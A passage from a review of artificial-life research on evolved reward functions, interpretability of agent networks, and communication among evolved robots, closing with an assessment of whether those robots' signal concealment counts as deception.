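The starting drive $D(H_0)$ is fixed, so maximising reward is the same as keeping the discounted drive low for the rest of the agent's life. This is true only if $\gamma$ is below 1. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, all the drives except the first and last cancel, so a long famine in between would not lower the total reward.

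A designer or evolution still has to supply the set points. The formula doesn't include offspring, so an agent at its set point of 50 gets no reward for storing the extra energy it might need to reproduce. The formula also leaves open whether such an agent would feel hungry, which a later section discusses.

### Rewards from birth and death alone

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, had no fitness score and no hand-written reward values. Their agents are discs on a flat surface. They move by pushing on the left and right sides of their bodies, and they eat a food item by touching it with their front. Every newborn gets a policy network with random weights, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains during its life. It also gets a reward function,

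$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of items it has just eaten and $|a_t|$ is the strength of its motor output. The agent inherits only the two weights, which started near zero in the first generation. A child's weights are its parent's plus random noise from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, kept between −10 and 10. Half of these mutations are smaller than 0.02, but about one in 80 is larger than 1, so a family can acquire a strong new want in a single birth.

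Energy follows a separate rule:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + n_t - 0.00002\,|a_t| - 0.001$$

At a motor output of 50, a step costs 0.002 units. One food item is worth 1 unit and so pays for 500 steps, or 1,000 steps of lying still. In the runs with poison, a poisonous item at −0.4 costs the agent 200 steps of movement. (The preprint also gives poison as −0.6, which would make it 300.)

Kanagawa and Doya chose these rates of energy use with some care. When they raised the fixed energy loss per step from 0.001 to 0.0015, three of ten populations died out within about a million steps, and at 0.002 nine of ten did. When they doubled the energy used for movement, all ten died out.

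Energy affects an agent's chances of dying and of reproducing, but it does not appear in the reward. Selection can therefore favour one thing while the agent learns to pursue another. The chance of dying in any one step, called the hazard, depends on energy $e$ and age $t$:

$$h(t,e) = \frac{0.01}{1 + 0.02\,e^{0.2\,e}} + 0.0000002\; e^{0.000004\,t}$$

(The raised $e$ after each number is the usual mathematical constant, and the $e$ in its exponent is energy.) Age matters little for most of a life. Putting in three energy levels for a newborn gives:

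| Energy | Chance of death per step | Average life if energy stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0098 | about 100 steps |
| 20 | 0.0048 | about 210 steps |
| 50 | 0.000023 | about 44,000 steps |

These figures don't fit the rest of the experiment very well. The founders began with 20 units, and an agent's chance of giving birth could never exceed 0.0004 per step, so deaths should have outnumbered births by about twelve to one. Yet none of the ten test runs at these settings died out. Kanagawa and Doya also write that well-fed agents reproduce more, but their printed birth formula, $0.0004/(1+e^{0.1\,e})$, falls as energy rises, from 0.0002 at zero energy to 0.000003 at 50. Their later model has a printed birth formula that rises with energy and a different energy term for the hazard. With the 2024 constants, that term gives about 0.0002 at zero energy and 0.000004 at 20, which fits their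 reported average lifetime of 6,310 steps much better. The simulation probably ran on something closer to the later formulas, so the table is best read as describing the printed model.

### What the agents came to want

Kanagawa and Doya ran the basic world five times, each for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Nobody had specified that food is good, but the reward for food became positive in almost all agents in all five runs, usually with a weight above 4. Agents with a positive weight learned to eat, so they had more energy and more children.

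The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect when movement uses energy. In the other two it became large and positive, so these agents liked moving for its own sake. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this positive reward helps newborns, which have never eaten and have nothing else to learn from. The update schedule supports this idea, because the policy is updated only once every 1,024 steps. An agent with an average lifetime therefore gets only about six updates, so a reward that is available from the first step must be very useful.

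The reward for movement can also outweigh the reward for food. Suppose both weights are 5 and the agent moves at an output of 50. According to the printed formula, each step then earns 2.5, so two steps of movement are worth as much as a meal. The later model divides motor output by its maximum of about 114, which lowers the reward to roughly 0.02 per step. But agents in the basic world ate only about one item per 1,000 steps, and over that many steps movement would still earn 22, compared with 5 for the meal. Someone who knew this agent's reward function but not its history would reasonably conclude that its main goal was to move.

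Plentiful food stopped most of this evolution. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents lived for about 121,000 steps on average, the food reward stayed only slightly positive, and the movement reward showed no clear trend. Almost nothing evolved when the food was concentrated in the centre, either. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since agents there could eat enough regardless of what they wanted. Having fewer births may also have limited evolution in the small world, because the weights change only at birth and agents lived 19 times as long, so far fewer were born during the run. When the food patch moved from corner to corner, life was about as hard as in the basic world, and the movement reward came out mostly negative in all five runs.

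Agents could sense poison separately from food and had a separate reward weight for it, but in most runs that weight became positive, so they learned to like something that shortened their lives. The reward weight for ordinary food was larger and much more stable. In another set of runs, where poor food was worth 0.2 units, the weight for poor food varied from negative to positive, even though eating it was always a small gain.

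Kanagawa and Doya suggest that evolution settles the main reward and leaves minor ones free to vary. That explains why the poison weight varied but not why it was usually positive. A likely reason is that poison was fairly mild and rare. The world held up to 120 food items and 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate everything it touched would gain about 0.65 units per item on average, or 0.6 with the stronger poison. A newborn starts with a random network and gets six updates, so it may do better learning to touch everything than learning to touch everything except poison. To test this, one could make poison deadlier or let agents learn faster, and see whether the weight turns negative.

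A homeostatic reward would have avoided the problem because it depends on the agent's energy level. Kanagawa and Doya's agents receive their energy level as a policy input, but their reward function only counts items.

### Fear of predators, but not of pits

An agent can't learn from poison that kills at the first bite, or from a predator that eats it. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya added predators that eat the prey, and gave each agent two more inherited weights, one for seeing a predator nearby and one for seeing prey. A negative weight for predators works like fear, because the prey learns to avoid the sight of them before one ever touches it.

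In three of the five standard runs, most prey evolved this fear. In the other two, most evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya think staying in groups had partly replaced running away. Every run contained some prey that feared predators and some that found seeing them rewarding. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the family tree split about halfway through. After that, one branch lived in larger groups, while the other, more fearful branch kept to itself and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful branch eventually outnumbered the other. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had wider mouths, which made it easier for them to catch prey.

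The researchers then replaced the predators with pits that didn't move. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a large amount given that reproduction takes 20 to 30. In all five runs that avoided extinction, agents evolved to *like* the sight of pits. Food had built up around the pits, apparently because it lasted longer there, and a well-fed agent could survive three or four falls. Many agents died close to a pit, but over many lives, going near pits must have produced more offspring than staying away, even though pits were harmful.

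When predators had wide mouths, their own reward for eating tended to become negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that holding back keeps predators from wiping out their prey. In one run where the predators went extinct, their rewards for eating and for seeing prey had been high just before. That explanation is possible, but restraint is hard for selection to maintain when a greedy individual can take the food that others leave. Also, only about two dozen predators were alive at a time, and the standard runs lasted around 50 predator generations. Weights can drift far by chance in a population that small.

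### Parents that adjust the reward

Mutation changes a population's wants slowly. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tests a faster method, in which a mother adjusts her reward weights to her own experience and passes them on to her offspring. The creatures, called Ents, live in a simulated 3D world where they eat plants, mate and pick up objects. Bailey set the initial rewards by hand, at 0.3 for eating, 1 for each offspring and −1 for dying early. He also gave the Ents 0.3 for each coin they picked up, although coins gave them no benefit.

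Each Ent inherits a weight for every reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it should have collected by a given age. When a mother gives birth, the rule compares what she has collected, $A_i$, with the expectation for her age, $E_i$:

$$w_i^{\text{child}} = \begin{cases} w_i + \beta_i & \text{if } A_i > E_i \\ w_i - \beta_i & \text{if } A_i < E_i \end{cases}$$

The expectation moves up or down in the same way, and only the pain weight stays fixed. By itself, this rule strengthens whatever a mother does a lot of, good or bad. For example, an Ent that collects many coins passes on a higher reward for coins. The birth rate corrects this, because Ents that spend their time on coins have fewer offspring to inherit that reward.

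Bailey tested this by dropping coins into the world. A steady supply of 30 every ten seconds was harmless, but 50 or more always led to extinction because the Ents gathered coins instead of eating and mating. He then raised the supply gradually from 10 to well over 100, at two different speeds. With fixed rewards, every population died out, whether or not the Ents kept learning and whether or not their genes evolved. With adjustable rewards, 10 of 12 populations survived the faster increase and 8 of 10 survived the slower one. The coin reward fell from 0.3 to about 0.04, and the Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer abandoned food for them.

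More learning would not have had the same effect, at least not in time. A learner with a fixed reward function gets better at obtaining what it already wants, which in this world was coins. Populations that kept learning lasted longer than those that didn't, but they also collected more coins before they collapsed.

Bailey also turned the coins into vitamins or poison. When coins gave energy and improved the chance of reproducing, the coin reward rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs, and the reward for eating dropped as low as 0.04. When coins were a weak poison, the coin reward fell to around 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. A stronger poison killed all 12 populations after about 25 maximum lifespans. The stronger poison was also introduced at the faster rate, so comparing the two tests doesn't establish that wants can follow survival only if the harm is mild enough.

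These results are harder to compare with Kanagawa and Doya's because all the Ents share a single policy network, which learns from every Ent's rewards. An Ent born with a low coin reward therefore doesn't behave differently from its neighbours. Instead, it pulls the shared policy slightly away from coins, a process Bailey describes as effectively a majority vote. Letting the Ents' bodies evolve too did not reliably help, either. With body evolution, all 12 populations died out under the faster coin increase.

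### Fitness as the reward

Evolved rewards have to keep changing even in a world with fixed physics. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) calls a reward aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises fitness. When every agent is learning, what works for one depends on what the others currently do, so the best reward function keeps changing, and evolved rewards always lag somewhat behind it.

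Their solution is to write fitness into the reward. Let $k(i,j)$ be the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common. At each step, agent $i$ receives

$$r_t^i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(i,j)$$

which includes 1 for itself. When it dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of what it would have gone on earning from the relatives it leaves behind. An agent with four living clones earns 5 per step, and after its death the total continues at 4. Death therefore costs relatively little, and if it leads to one extra surviving clone, it costs nothing.

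Abrantes and colleagues tested this in a world where agents gather food, attack each other and reproduce by cloning. A killer gets half of its victim's stored food. At first the agents learned to survive and to attack everyone. They then got better at gathering food and began to multiply. This put them next to relatives more often, and violence within families peaked. Later they learned to recognise kin and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back, which lowered the average lifespan but increased the population. A reward for staying alive, or a homeostatic one, would have pushed the old agents to resist.

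In a separate comparison, the same reward produced larger populations than a standard evolutionary algorithm did. When families of both kinds shared a world, those from the evolutionary algorithm quickly died out. That algorithm was not designed for worlds where competitors keep changing, which put it at some disadvantage.

Such a reward is only possible in a simulation, where a program can count every agent's genes, even after the agent being rewarded has died. The genes in these worlds also do very little. In the cloning world, each agent has one gene, which serves as a family label. In a second world, with mating and 32 genes, every agent runs the same policy whatever its genes are. The agents try to spread copies of arbitrary labels because the designers chose to reward that.

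Aligning the reward with fitness did not make the reward easy to learn from. Abrantes and colleagues guarantee only that their reward is aligned with fitness, and they say another reward might produce fitter agents. They used a denser version of their reward for the runs in which old agents let themselves be eaten. They also used a denser version in the world with mating, to speed up training.

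## What forms inside the agents' networks?

The wants in the previous section were fairly easy to interpret because most came down to a few inherited numbers. Policies are harder to interpret because even a small policy network can have hundreds of weights, and neither evolution nor reinforcement learning produces a description of what each weight does. To study what these networks compute, researchers have borrowed most of their methods from neuroscience, with the advantage that they can record every unit at every step and change any of them.

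### Recording, removing and probing

Suppose red items are poisonous, and three units in an agent's network, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, each switch to 1 on a red item and stay at 0 otherwise. The agent eats whenever this score is positive:

$$s_{\text{eat}} = 0.5 - u_1 - u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$$

On a red item the score is −1.5, so the agent leaves it alone.

The simplest method is to record the units' activity while the agent moves around and see what it correlates with. Here all three units would look like poison detectors, although $u_3$ has no effect on anything.

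Removing a unit, which researchers call ablation, means setting its activity to zero. If the agent's behaviour changes, it depended on that unit. Removing $u_3$ changes nothing, as expected. Removing $u_1$ alone also changes nothing, because the score only rises to −0.5. The agent starts eating poison only when $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both gone, so a unit can matter even if removing it alone changes nothing. Other units carry no information but are always on and keep other units near their thresholds, so removing one can ruin the agent's behaviour. Clamping the unit, or holding it at a fixed value such as its average, avoids this problem.

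A *probe* is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property off the network's activity. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the agent is standing on poison, a linear probe computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of unit activities and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to some recordings and then tests the probe on others. High accuracy shows that the information is there in an easily readable form. It doesn't show that the agent uses it, since a probe that reads only $u_3$ would be right every time. Networks with random weights also pass on a good deal of information from their inputs, so a careful study runs the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

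### A neuron that switches between searching and grazing

In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) recorded and clamped neurons in evolved agents that had 15 to 50 neurons each. Poison was scattered across a walled grid, and food appeared only in a zone in the south-west corner. Agents could sense items in their own cell and the three cells ahead, but they could tell food from poison only by smell, when the item was directly underneath them. Some agents also had a position sensor. A life lasted 150 steps, and fitness was the food eaten minus the poison eaten, scaled to a maximum of 1.

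The successful agents had two ways of moving. Outside the food zone they searched, going in straight lines and ignoring items to either side. Inside it they grazed, turning to examine neighbouring items and staying within a small area. In every successful agent, one neuron controlled the switch between the two. The agent searched everywhere when the researchers clamped this neuron on, and grazed everywhere when they clamped it off. They called it a command neuron, after cells in animals such as crayfish that can each trigger a whole pattern of behaviour.

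In agents with a position sensor, this neuron was active outside the food zone and silent inside it. Agents without one had a neuron with much the same pattern. Judging by recordings from the original arena, both kinds of agent would seem to have a rough map, but they behaved differently when Aharonov-Barki and colleagues moved the food to the north wall. The agents with a position sensor kept grazing in the old corner, and their fitness fell almost to zero. In the other agents, the neuron's silent area moved with the food. These agents could also handle two food zones, grazing in one for a while and then leaving to find the other.

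In the agents without a position sensor, the neuron acted as a timer. Eating switched it off for about five steps on average. Then some combination of inputs pushed it over its threshold, and a strong connection to itself kept it on until the next meal. As a result, agents kept grazing while they were finding food and went off to search when they had found none for a while.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the neuron with a random switch. Eating turned the switch off, and at each later step it came back on with probability $p$ if the agent sensed a wall and $q$ if it didn't. With the best values of $p$ and $q$, agents scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best agent with its real neuron. A switch with only two parameters thus reproduces most of the neuron's contribution. The real neuron's values, 0.51 and 0.08, gave nearly the best score the switch could reach, so evolution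 had set them well.

The timer depended partly on poison. The networks contain no randomness, so the variation in timing had to come from their inputs, including the scattered poison. When the researchers removed all the poison from the arena, performance dropped by 10%, even though agents should do at least as well without it.

In one of the best agents, the command neuron was the only hidden neuron that mattered. Clamping it to its average activity clearly lowered fitness, while clamping all the other hidden neurons to theirs made no significant difference. What remains of the network is small enough to write down:

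$$o = f(W x + R\, o' + c\, v + b)$$

Here $x$ is the sensor readings, $o'$ the previous outputs, $b$ a set of constants and $c$ the state of the command neuron, which is 0 or 1. When $c$ is 1, the neuron adds its weights $v$ to the output scores, and the agent searches instead of grazing, using the same wiring. The ability to tell food from poison is in $W$, the direct connections from sensors to outputs. This ability evolved first, and it remained after everything the researchers did to the hidden neurons.

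The agent therefore has an internal state that roughly means "there is food around here", and its behaviour depends on that state. A later section discusses whether this is enough to call the state a concept.

### When to leave a patch of food

Grazing agents also have to decide when a patch has become too poor to be worth staying in. The biologist Eric Charnov worked out the best answer in 1976, in what he called the marginal value theorem. Let $r(n)$ be the food gained per step after $n$ steps in a patch, and $\tau$ the number of steps it takes to reach the next one. The forager wants the highest average intake over the whole cycle of travelling and eating, which is

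$$\frac{\int_0^n r(u)\,du}{\tau + n}$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that it should leave when $r(n)$ has fallen to exactly this average. If the food declines by about 1% per step, so that $r(n) = r_0 e^{-0.01n}$, the condition becomes

$$e^{0.01n} = 1 + 0.01(n + \tau)$$

If the journey takes 30 steps, the forager should leave after about 69 steps, when the rate has fallen to half its initial value. If the journey takes 100 steps, it should stay for about 115 steps, until the rate has fallen to a third of its initial value.

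In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) gave this problem to twelve agents in a flat 3D world with two patches. Each patch's reward declined at the rate just described, and the patch darkened as it did. When an agent entered one patch, the other refilled. Like animals, the agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart. On average they left 15.8 steps later than was optimal, a small delay given that a typical visit lasted about 122 steps.

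Most of that delay probably comes from discounting. The agents learned with $\gamma$ below 1, so a reward they had to travel to counted for less than one available immediately, and staying a bit longer was the right choice. Once Wispinski and colleagues allowed for this, the average delay was only 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8. This average slightly understates the agents' timing errors, because they tended to leave slightly early at some distances and slightly late at others, and these differences partly cancel out.

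In some of one agent's 256 memory units, activity climbed during a visit, and it climbed faster on shorter visits. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of monkeys behave the same way during a patch-foraging task on a computer. Both fit the theory of evidence accumulation, in which a signal builds until it reaches a threshold and the animal leaves. The match was only partial. When travel takes longer, the monkeys' signal climbs more slowly and has further to go to reach the threshold, whereas in the agent only the distance to the threshold changed.

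This evidence comes only from recordings, so the climbing signal might drive the decision or just accompany it. The signal can't just be tracking the patch as it darkens, since the food declined the same way on short and long visits. A good test would be to clamp the signal halfway up and see whether the agent stays.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that good timing in leaving a patch comes from prediction. They compared an agent that learns a world model (a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get next) with two agents that learn without one. The agent with the world model left patches at close to Charnov's optimal time. One of the others, trained with a standard algorithm called PPO, stayed far too long, and stayed longest in the layout where it should have left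 soonest. The third failed to learn the task.

This shows that a world model helps, but it isn't necessary, because Wispinski and colleagues' agents came close to the optimum without one. Those agents trained for much longer, though, about 120 million steps compared with 1.5 million. Fonseca and colleagues did not tune any of their algorithms, so PPO might have done better with other settings or more training. Most likely, predicting the future lets an agent learn good timing from less experience.

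### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An agent needs an internal map more when it can't see its destination. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. These agents didn't eat or die, and they earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. They could sense only their own movement, without vision or touch, and they had a general-purpose memory network with no built-in map.

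The blind agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never been in. Their paths scored 62.9% for efficiency, where a failure counts as 0 and a success counts as the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46% on the same measure, even when it was given the shorter way around each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

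The agents also had no collision sensor, but a linear probe of their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether their last move had ended in a collision. Ten of the 3,072 memory values were enough for 96% accuracy. The agents had evidently learned to treat a forward move that didn't change their position as a collision.

After one agent had found its way from a start to a goal, Wijmans and colleagues put its final memory into a second agent at the same start. The second agent skipped the first one's detours, and its efficiency was 85.0%. It did equally well travelling from the goal back to the start, which would be difficult with only a memorised list of turns.

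The jump from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 72%, so they were already more efficient than the first agents. Starting with a first agent's memory added the other 13 points. That is still a large gain, and a transplant is much better evidence than a probe because it changes where an agent goes. But the researchers trained the second agent to use these memories, so the result shows only that the memory contains a usable layout, though the first agent may have used it differently or only in part.

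A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it drew from an untrained network's memory. Loops that led nowhere were largely missing from the memory, which helps explain the shortcuts.

When Wijmans and colleagues tried the same thing on agents with a depth camera, they found no convincing sign of a map. They suspect that maps form only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the doorway may not need to remember where the doorway is.

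Survival worlds add food that runs out and has to be found again. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built one on a 96-by-96 grid, where the agent sees only 9 by 11 cells at a time. Cows provide food, lakes provide water, and predators appear near the food. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half. The trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops, then returned fairly directly to places where they had eaten, preferring those where they had met fewer predators. A linear probe on the memory units could recover the agent's position relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

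Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour that emerges without a world model. However, the agents were also trained to output their own position, with the simulator supplying the right answer. Without that extra task, the probe did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. This suggests that knowing one's position is useful in a big world, and that a reward for staying alive was not enough to teach it here. Being able to read an agent's future position from its network also doesn't show that the agent has a plan, since the position of an agent that tends to keep to its course is fairly predictable anyway.

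Maze agents provide more direct evidence that a network uses such a signal. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained agents on 10-by-10 mazes with a 3-by-3 view and a reward only for success. The agents reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. Jin and Jia turned each path into a small image and looked for combinations of unit activities that rose and fell with features of those images. The ten best matches all had correlations above 0.8. When they disturbed the activity along those ten combinations, paths became twice as long and the success rate halved, so the agents needed that part of their activity. Before concluding that they needed it as a map, we would also want to know whether an equally strong disturbance elsewhere in the network does less damage.

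### Turning a network into a formula

Another way to understand a network is symbolic distillation, which looks for a short rule that acts the same way, without examining the network's insides. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues applied it to evolved grass-eaters in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-Life Agents* (November 2026). Each agent has 11 inputs, including the grass in each direction, nearby agents, its energy and its age. A network with 300 weights turns these into one of five actions: a step in one of four directions or staying put.

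Searching for a matching formula by trial and error is slow, so Wang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict it. They generated 450,100 random formulas, ran each on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover the formula from the results. The trained transformer produced a formula in about 0.6 seconds from 64 examples of an agent's inputs and actions. On average, these formulas matched the agents better than those from a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes.

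One agent, which had lived for 434 steps, came out as

$$\text{action} = \arg\max(g_{\leftarrow},\ g_{\uparrow},\ g_{\rightarrow},\ a)$$

where each $g$ is the amount of grass in a direction, scaled down with distance, and $a$ is the agent's age on a scale from 0 to 1. The four places in the list stand for left, up, right and down. The agent goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, until its age exceeds all three amounts, and then it goes down. The formula gave the same action as the network on 509 of 512 random inputs. It also shows what the agent ignores, which includes its own energy, the other agents and any grass below it. Reading that off 300 weights would be very difficult.

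The match holds for random inputs, but a living agent meets a much narrower range of situations. Wang and colleagues also kept only 243 of 5.6 million agents. One condition was that an agent make the most energy-rich choice at least 75% of the time, which favours agents that a rule like "go where the grass is" describes well.

The agents could also distil their own networks into formulas and teach these to each other. In a small world where the only formula allowed was "go to the most grass", teaching seemed to make them live longer. In a larger world with the full range of formulas, it had no clear effect. The benefit in the small world therefore probably came more from the rule the researchers had chosen than from anything the agents had worked out.

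The method also relies on the agents having no memory. An agent with a command neuron may turn towards an item just after a meal and walk past the same item ten steps later, even though its sensor readings are identical. A formula that uses only the current readings can't match both actions. It would also need the command neuron's state, and finding that neuron requires examining the agent's network.

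### Patterns that may do nothing

A sceptic could argue that much of this structure would appear in almost any network, and *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* supports that view with networks that were built to recognise objects in photographs and had never had to navigate. The researchers moved a simulated viewer around a virtual room and fed what it saw to these networks. Many units responded to particular places, directions or walls, much like the "place cells" and similar cells found in rats. A linear probe could recover the viewer's location, even from networks with random weights. The probe still worked when the researchers retrained it without the units that looked most spatial.

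Two of the three reviewers of that work thought its conclusions went too far. One pointed out that reading a location from many weakly tuned units is not surprising, and that the networks never performed a navigation task. Showing that spatial units are unnecessary would require removing them from a network that navigates and testing whether it still can. The other reviewer noted that rats' spatial cells persist in the dark, which a purely visual explanation does not account for.

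Both sides have a point, and the objection is stronger against some of these experiments than others. It is strongest against the position signal of Simmons-Edler and colleagues and the climbing activity of Wispinski and colleagues, where the evidence is that a pattern exists and resembles something in animals. It is weaker against the blind agents, because they had nothing to look at, untrained networks did much worse, and a transplanted memory changed the route. It barely applies to the command neurons, because switching them immediately changes the agent's behaviour.

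Many foragers also manage without a map. The grass-eaters of Wang and colleagues have no memory, and neither do the 60,000 agents of Bejjani and colleagues, described in a later section. Their food is usually close enough to sense, so they can simply respond to what they sense. Memory helps when the sensors leave out something important, such as whether the last few steps led to food or where a wall was. In the world of Simmons-Edler and colleagues, agents without memory did much worse than agents with it, so that world would be a good place to disturb the position signal and test whether agents can still find their way back to food.

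## What changes when agents compete for the same food?

Most of the networks that researchers have examined closely came from agents that foraged alone. Agents that compete for the same food also give each other information, because an agent that stays in one place has probably found something to eat. The roboticist Dario Floreano, the biologist Laurent Keller and their colleagues in Lausanne ran a series of experiments on how this information affects the way agents evolve.

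### Robots with blue lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, which robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on the food disc and lost one if it was on the poison disc.

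Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The light used no energy, but a robot that attracted others could lose its place at the food, because only eight of the ten robots fitted around it and they sometimes pushed each other away. The network had ten inputs wired directly to three outputs, two for driving and one for the light. Its thirty weights were random in the first generation, so blue light had no meaning yet.

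Floreano and colleagues made the ten robots in each colony clones in half of the experiments and unrelated in the other half. They also chose parents in two ways. Under individual selection, the 200 best robots out of 1,000 became parents. Under colony selection, the parents were all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies, including any that had scored badly. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations, then compared them with populations whose lights they had disabled.

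| Colony members | Selection | Where robots flashed | Score compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | By colony | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Individual | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | By colony | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individual | Mostly away from food | Lower |

Mitri's doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), gives the three gains as between 7.1% and 16.7% and the loss as 4.7%.

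The first three combinations produced honest signals, meaning that a robot could do better by responding to them. Among clones under colony selection, robots approached blue light in all 12 populations that flashed near food and avoided it in seven of the eight that flashed near poison. The populations that flashed near food scored higher on average, 259.6 against 197.0. A robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and its blue light stays visible when the crowd blocks the food's red light.

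Eight populations kept the worse code because changing only part of it would make the robots do worse. Suppose a colony flashes near poison and avoids blue. A mutation that makes its robots flash near food instead would drive them away from the food, because they still avoid blue. A mutation that makes them approach blue would lead them to the poison. Both changes together would help, but they are very unlikely to happen in one step. None of the 20 populations changed its code in the last 200 generations.

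Four populations in the other two honest treatments did switch from signalling poison to signalling food. Robots in these treatments flashed only 18.3% or 24.0% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82.3% among clones under colony selection, so their colonies had little to lose by changing the signal.

Unrelated robots under individual selection had no reason to help each other, because every robot in the colony was competing to be among the best 200. They tended to flash when far from the food, yet robots in 17 of the 20 populations still approached blue light.

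### A light that gives away too much

Robots may follow a light even when others show it in the wrong places. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced this habit to the first few generations. They began by making robots flash at random, half of the time, wherever they were. The light was still an accidental cue to the food's location, because robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there, and a crowd of robots flashing at random is brighter than a single one. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly stronger near the food than in the rest of the arena, and after the ninth generation robots were attracted to it.

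To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue they contained. If $p_q$ is the fraction of the time that the food lay in the quarter with rank $q$, the information is

$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

$I$ is 0 when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 when it is always in the brightest one. If the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%, $I$ is 0.12.

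Mitri and colleagues let flashing evolve in unrelated robots under individual selection. In the first three generations, the robots flashed about half the time wherever they were. As they got better at finding food, the information in their flashes rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. Crowds then put robots that flashed while feeding at a disadvantage, so those that stayed dark at the food left more offspring. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to flash near the food than near the poison or anywhere else.

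But the information never fell to zero, and robots were still slightly attracted to blue light after 500 generations. Mitri and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. A robot benefits from staying dark near food only if others would otherwise follow its light. As the light becomes less informative, robots follow it less, and selection against flashing weakens. Mutations then keep making some robots flash near food again. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near the food, but 11.2% flashed there more than half the time.

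The evidence for this loop is decent but not very strong. Across generations, selection against flashing near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, as the explanation requires. But the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. The researchers also cut mutation and recombination rates a hundredfold for the last 250 generations. Flashing near food fell from 12% to 8% of the time, much less than expected if mutation had been counteracting steady selection. The final rate also varied widely between populations, which would fit a few of them flashing most of the time and the rest hardly ever. Selection was probably so weak by then that much of the outcome was due to chance.

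With fewer mutations, the light still revealed just as much about where the food was. Fewer robots had harmful mutations, so more of them found the food, and the larger crowd there made up for the less frequent flashes. A robot can switch off only its own light, so it can't stop the robots feeding beside it from revealing the food.

### Is "deception" the right word?

Floreano and colleagues called the behaviour of unrelated robots deceptive. National Geographic ran the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, although the article itself describes robots that became "more secretive".

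If deceiving means trying to give someone a false belief, these robots can't do it. Their sensors connect directly to their motors and light through a few dozen weights, with nothing in between that could represent another robot or its beliefs. Biologists often use the word without requiring beliefs. Great tits, for example, give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from crowded food, and biologists can call this deceptive without knowing what the birds think. Mitri's thesis similarly defines a signal as deceptive if it leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it.

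Even by this definition, the case is doubtful. Colonies did 4.7% worse with lights than without, which looks like deception. But the light still pointed towards the food more often than chance, and robots that were slightly attracted to it had the highest average score. The robots also came to flash less, especially near the food, whereas luring others away would have required them to keep flashing elsewhere or flash more there. Mitri concluded that the robots were concealing information and "did not evolve to deceive each other".

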